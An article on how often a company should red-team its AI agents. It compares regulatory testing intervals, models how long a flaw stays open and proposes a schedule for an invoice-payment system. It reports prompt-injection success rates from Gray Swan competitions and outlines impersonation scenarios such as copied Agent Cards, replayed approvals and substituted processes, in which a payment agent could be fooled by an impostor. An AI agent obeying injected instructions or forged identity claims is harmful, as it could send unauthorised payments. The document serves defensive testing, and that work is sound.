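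The rates do not predict results for deployed systems. The attackers had more information than most real attackers would, the organisers asked vendors to switch off extra filters, and the agents got only one turn. The rates also depend on which attacks are used. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports another Gray Swan test in which "very strong" attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 4.7% of the time in a single attempt and 63% of the time within 100 attempts.

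In an earlier Gray Swan competition, 62,000 of 1.8 million attempts succeeded, or 3.4% (Gray Swan, 2025). This is close to the later 3.2%, but the models, scenarios and conditions for success had changed, so agents could have become safer despite the similar rates. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the newer competition now recurs and was held in the last quarter of 2025, the first quarter of 2026, and then in April, June, July and August.

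The competition tested prompt injection, not agent-to-agent impersonation, so no participant had to forge another agent's message or get past an identity check. Some hidden texts did claim to come from an administrator or the user, and attempts that used this tactic succeeded 3.4% of the time, barely above the overall rate. Most attempts combined several tactics, so the 3.4% figure doesn't isolate the effect of the claim. It also can't be used to estimate how often an agent posing as an orchestrator would get paid.

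### Model faults and system faults

The competition tested models one at a time, an approach that Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) criticise in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*. They argue that AI red teaming now looks for flaws in individual models and neglects the systems around them, including the people, the organisation and the ways agents affect one another. They also object to red teams starting only after a company has built something. They think a red team should question a system from its conception to its retirement, including whether it needs AI at all.

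Red-team exercises that test each model alone can miss impersonation. If the orchestrator accepts a reply from any process that answers at the supplier-records agent's address, another process can impersonate that agent, however cautious the agent itself is.

The best argument for isolated tests is that a company needs them to understand what happens in the whole system. In the Agent Card example, a test of the complete system would show no payments, and only a separate check of the model's choices would show that it picked the impostor 80% of the time. Tests of single models are also cheap enough to repeat hundreds of times, unlike tests involving defenders. Majumdar and colleagues themselves call the two levels of testing complementary and want the results of each to guide the other. They also concede that cybersecurity methods may not transfer fully to AI, and they do not count the system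 faults that existing exercises have missed.

The reply does not answer their objection about timing. The invoice exercise measures detection, containment and logging across the whole system, but it does not evaluate the system's design. It can show that an impostor gets past a check, but not whether an agent should be able to pay £18,000 without a person's approval. The exercise lead could ask the head of finance and the builders that question before they add another agent, while the design is still easy to change.

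## Whether six months is the right interval

The invoice company runs its exercises every six months, in March and September. Microsoft's guidance on Zero Trust security, in which a system verifies every request, even one from inside its own network, suggests that interval for lower-risk agents and quarterly tests for high-risk ones. It also suggests extra tests after significant changes, such as a model upgrade or a new MCP connection. Microsoft calls this a reasonable starting cadence but gives no data or calculation for either interval.

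This advice comes from a vendor promoting its own product. The guidance refers to "scans", which Microsoft's Foundry Control Plane schedules and runs automatically. A scan costs far less than a ten-day exercise with human attackers and defenders, so an interval that suits one may not suit the other. The payment agent is also hard to class as lower-risk, since it can send £18,000 without review. Under Microsoft's scheme, it should probably be tested every three months.

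No published policy appears to prescribe a six-monthly exercise specifically for agent-to-agent impersonation. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommended "regular" red teaming of AI agents and protection for messages between them, but it set no interval. The financial playbook *Control 2.20 — Verification & Testing* requires every attack library to include a test for "impersonation", but it doesn't specify who impersonates whom, and none of its intervals is six months.

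The closest match on timing is a rule in India. *Red Teaming Under the CSCRF*, a summary by the security vendor CyberNX, reports that the country's securities regulator requires market infrastructure institutions and some other regulated firms to hold red-team exercises every six months. Deloitte (2023) listed the same interval in its summary of the regulator's consultation. But the rule concerns an institution's security as a whole, and impersonation between agents would be at most a small part of that.

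### Why other rules chose their intervals

The best-explained six-month rule protects payment card data. Under PCI DSS, the card industry's security standard, a company can use segmentation to separate the systems that hold card data from the rest of its network. Service providers that rely on segmentation must test it at least every six months and after any change to it (PCI Security Standards Council, *How often must service providers test penetration testing segmentation controls*, 2025). They used to test it once a year, but the six-month interval became compulsory in February 2018 (PCI Security Standards Council, *How does PCI DSS Requirement impact timing of penetration tests*).

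WithPCI's *11.4.6 Additional requirement for service providers* reproduces the standard's reasons for the six-month interval. Service providers typically hold more card data than other companies, and a break-in at one can give attackers access to many of its customers. Their networks are also larger and change more often, so the separation is more likely to fail. Providers that serve several customers from shared systems must also test the separation between those customers every six months, according to WithPCI's *A1.1.4 The effectiveness of logical separation controls used to separate customer environments*.

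An identity check between agents is like segmentation in that both can work when first built and fail later because somebody changed something nearby. If frequent change justified a move from twelve months to six, it may justify an even shorter interval for a system whose instructions and tools change every few weeks. SecurityMetrics' *New 3.2 Requirements for Penetration Testing and Segmentation*, from a company that runs such tests, suggests quarterly testing if firewall rules change more than twice a year. The standard itself describes testing every six months as the minimum and recommends testing as often as possible.

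Under a US rule on customer data, eCFR's *§ 314.4 Elements*, a financial institution without effective continuous monitoring must run a penetration test every year and a vulnerability assessment at least every six months. It must also repeat the assessment after material changes to its business, and whenever it has reason to know of circumstances that could seriously affect its security. The six-monthly assessment searches for publicly known vulnerabilities, so it would be unlikely to find a missing signature check in the invoice company's own code.

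The most demanding test has the longest interval. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, or DORA, requires financial firms to test all systems behind critical or important functions at least yearly. Selected firms must also undergo a threat-led penetration test at least every three years, in which testers use intelligence about real attackers to attack live systems. The authority can ask a firm to do this more or less often. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) allots about four weeks to gathering intelligence and at least twelve to the attack phase. Neither text gives a reason for the three-year interval, but a firm that repeated those sixteen weeks every six months would be running a test for most of the year.

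NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, sets no interval for red-team exercises. In the Aerospace Corporation's copy, the red-team control, CA-8(2), has a blank for "organization-defined red team exercises", which each organisation fills in. These exercises go beyond penetration tests by examining an organisation's ability to defend itself, according to the accompanying guidance in myctrl.tools' *CA-8(2) Red Team Exercises*. A programme that adopts the control can add a timetable. FedRAMP, through which US federal agencies approve cloud services, has assessors validate a provider's red-team plan and report at the first assessment and at each annual assessment, according to its *CA-8(2) requires Red Team exercises*.

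The financial playbook varies the interval by risk. It is part of FSI-AgentGov, a framework published on GitHub, not a regulator's rule. Firms run its attack tests yearly, quarterly or monthly, depending on the agent's tier, and top-tier agents also get a test at each release and a yearly outside assessment. A "quarterly" test can come up to 100 days after the last one, and the system reports it as late only after a further week.

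| Schedule | Interval | What it tests | Also after changes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's guidance | 3 months for high-risk agents, 6 for lower-risk ones | AI agents, by scan | Yes |
| FSI-AgentGov | 12, 3 or 1 months, by tier | Financial firms' AI agents | At each release in the top tier; a release gate in all tiers |
| PCI DSS, service providers | 6 months | Separation of card data from other networks | Yes |
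| US customer data rule, without continuous monitoring | 6 months for vulnerability assessments, 12 for penetration tests | Information systems | Yes, for the assessments |
| DORA, general tests | 12 months | Systems behind critical or important functions | For some market infrastructure, before each deployment |
| DORA, threat-led tests | 3 years | People, processes and live systems together | At the authority's request |
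| NIST CA-8(2) | The organisation decides | Defence against a simulated attacker | The organisation decides |

### How long a flaw stays open

A simple model shows what the interval buys. Suppose that an engineer accidentally removes the payment agent's signature check at some random moment between two exercises. The company holds an exercise every T months, each exercise finds the flaw with probability d, and the repair takes R months. The flaw's average time in the live system has three parts:

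1. **The wait for the next exercise.** A random moment falls on average halfway between two exercises, so the wait is T/2.
2. **The exercises that miss the flaw.** On average (1 − d)/d exercises fail before one succeeds, and each failure adds another T months.
3. **The repair**, which adds R.

The total is

E = T/2 + T(1 − d)/d + R

With d = 0.7 and R = 1, a flaw stays open for an average of about 6.6 months (3 + 2.6 + 1) if exercises are six months apart, and about 3.8 months if they are three months apart. These inputs are illustrative and don't come from measurements of any company. Two exercises in a row would miss 9% of flaws, and on a six-month schedule those flaws would stay open for more than a year, well above the average.

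Triggered tests, which start after a change to the system, shorten the exposure. Let c be the share of flaw-introducing changes that receive one, with the same chance d of finding the flaw. A triggered test then catches a share cd of all flaws at once, and only the rest have to wait for the calendar:

E = R + (1 − cd)(T/2 + T(1 − d)/d)

If c = 0.8, triggered tests catch 56% of flaws, and the six-month average falls from 6.6 months to about 3.5.

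| Interval between exercises | Average exposure, calendar only | Average exposure with triggered tests after 80% of changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.9 months | 1.4 months |
| 3 months | 3.8 months | 2.2 months |
| 6 months | 6.6 months | 3.5 months |
| 12 months | 12.1 months | 5.9 months |

On these numbers, adding triggered tests to the six-month schedule helps slightly more than doubling the number of exercises. It helps even more if the triggered tests run before release and a failure blocks the release, because the flaws they catch never reach the live system. The average for the six-month schedule would then be about 2.9 months.

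The comparison between three and six months assumes that a quarterly exercise is as thorough as a half-yearly one, but a company with a fixed budget would have to shorten each exercise. Quarterly exercises would still leave flaws open for less time if each found more than about 42% of them, given that the longer exercises find 70%. That is a fair margin, though an exercise cut from ten days to five might miss the slow, multi-step attacks that scans don't cover.

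The most doubtful assumption is that successive misses are independent. If the red team misses a flaw because no scenario reaches it, the next exercise will miss it for the same reason. If half of all flaws are easy to find (d = 0.95) and half are hard (d = 0.45), the average d is still 0.7, but the average exposure on a six-month schedule rises from 6.6 months to 7.8. If 30% of flaws lie outside the red team's scenarios, the exercises won't find them at any interval, and the company needs to add scenarios rather than run exercises more often.

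The model also assumes that flaws appear at random times, that triggered tests start immediately, that repairs work the first time, and that nobody finds a flaw between tests. Most importantly for the company, it measures how long flaws last, not how much money they cost. A month with a missing signature check on payment orders could cost far more than a year with a flaw that exposes only the day's totals.

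### The argument for testing only after changes

In *How often should enterprises red team their AI agents?*, written for Akto, which sells automated red teaming, Harry (2026) argues against testing on a fixed schedule. A system that passed in March may be different by June because the provider has updated the model, somebody has added a tool, and engineers have edited the instructions four times. Any of those changes could reopen an attack route that was closed in March. Harry would therefore test whenever a company changes a model, its instructions or its safeguards, connects a new tool or data source, or widens an agent's permissions.

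The NHI Management Group, an industry group focused on software and machine identities, adds that a finding from a quarterly exercise can be obsolete before anyone fixes the problem. That is plausible for findings about how a model responds to particular wording, but less so for impersonation, because a payment agent that accepts forged signatures will keep accepting them however often its instructions are edited.

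Harry's example also points to a practical limit. Those six changes in three months would mean six triggered tests, so each one has to be automatic and narrow. And the list leaves out several changes that matter for impersonation, such as a new entry in the agent registry or new retry code. The invoice company could assign its four scenarios to changes like this:

| Change | Test to run |
|---|---|
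| A new model or new instructions for the payment agent | False role claim, with the software checks on and then off |
| A new registry entry, or an edit to the list of approved addresses | Copied Agent Card |
| New code or storage for the payment agent | Replayed approval, including the restart |
| New retry code, or a move of the supplier-records agent to another machine | Substituted process |
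| A new agent, key or permission | An update of the inventory, then every scenario that the new link makes possible |

A change can trigger a test only if the company knows about it. Engineers know when they release new code, but a model provider may update a hosted model without any release by the company, and an urgent fix may bypass the release process. In the model, triggered tests leave 44% of flaws undetected. Without scheduled tests, those flaws stay open until a later change triggers a test that covers them, which may take a long time in a stable system.

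### Reasons to keep a date in the calendar

Attackers can gain new tools between a company's releases. Microsoft (2026) gives an example in explaining why it revised its list of agent failures after a year. OpenClaw, an open-source framework for building agents, appeared in January 2026 and soon had more than 336,000 stars on GitHub, a rough measure of developers' interest. People created over 2,100 agents with it within 48 hours. A company that changed nothing in its own system that month would have had no trigger for an exercise, although outsiders could now build agents much more easily.

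Trust links can shift in the same way, for instance when the packaging supplier replaces its billing clerk with an agent. Deployment logs also don't record the arrival of a new finance clerk who has never seen an impostor alert. A regular exercise gives the exercise lead a reason to redo the inventory and ask who now relies on whom.

The people who respond to an attack also need practice. The European Commission requires threat-led tests to be covert, and the invoice company likewise keeps the date from most of its defenders. The Commission distinguishes these tests from conventional penetration tests, which often examine a single system and don't show how people, processes and technology cope together. Afterwards, attackers and defenders replay the attack to learn from it. A triggered test gives defenders little of this practice because it usually follows a release, when the builders are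 already watching closely. If an automatic test ran several times a month, defenders would soon learn to dismiss its alerts.

Fixed dates have a similar weakness, since defenders will come to expect an attack every March and September. The exercise lead can vary the dates without adding much delay. If the gaps alternate between four and eight months, the average wait for the next exercise rises by about ten days, from 3 months to about 3.3. The PCI rule wouldn't permit this schedule because it allows no gap longer than six months.

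The need for practice supports regular exercises but not any particular interval. AWS warns that untested controls "degrade quietly", but neither it nor the Commission gives a figure for how quickly a team's response gets worse. The rate probably depends on how often staff leave and how many real incidents the team handles between exercises.

### Combining the two

The dispute is narrower than Harry's opening advice suggests, because the same answer later recommends a deep manual exercise once or twice a year. AWS, another vendor with a testing product, recommends automated scans at each deployment and on a schedule, plus regular exercises led by people, but leaves the interval to each company's assessment of risk. PCI DSS and the US customer data rule have long called for tests both at a maximum interval and after changes. FMA's *DORA*, a summary from Austria's financial supervisor, lists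 larger changes, incidents and upgrades as reasons to test, in addition to the yearly minimum.

Harry gives the best reason for combining automated repeats with testing by people, which is that how often a company tests and how much its tests cover are separate problems. Automated repeats catch regressions, while people can look for new routes if they have a goal, such as getting an unauthorised payment to the dummy bank, and are free to reach it in any way the rules allow.

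For the invoice company, a reasonable schedule would be:

- **After each relevant change,** the matching automated scenario, with a failed software check blocking the release.
- **Every month,** all four automated scenarios, to cover changes that nobody noticed.
- **Every six months,** the ten-day exercise with human attackers and unwarned defenders.
- **Soon after a serious event,** such as a real impersonation attempt or the arrival of an outside agent that can order payments, an extra human-led exercise on the affected links.

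The monthly run is more frequent than Microsoft's quarterly figure for high-risk agents, but it should take little work once the builders have written the tests. In the model, it cuts the average exposure to about 1.4 months for flaws that the automated scenarios can find. Flaws that only people can find would still stay open for about 6.6 months, however often the scans run. If the company can't accept half a year of exposure on the payment link, it should hold a short human-led exercise on that link every quarter and keep the full one at six months. A company whose agents only draft text for people to review could reasonably hold the human-led exercise once a year.

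After a few exercises, the company can replace some of the illustrative inputs with its own. The change history often shows when an engineer introduced a flaw, so the company can calculate how long it was open. Repair times are in the engineers' records. To estimate d, the builders can plant known flaws in the test copy without telling the red team and count how many it finds. A small number of planted flaws gives only a rough estimate. If the red team finds 7 of 10, the 95% interval for d runs from about 35% to 93%, and the average exposure on a six-month schedule without triggered tests could be from about 4 to 15 months.
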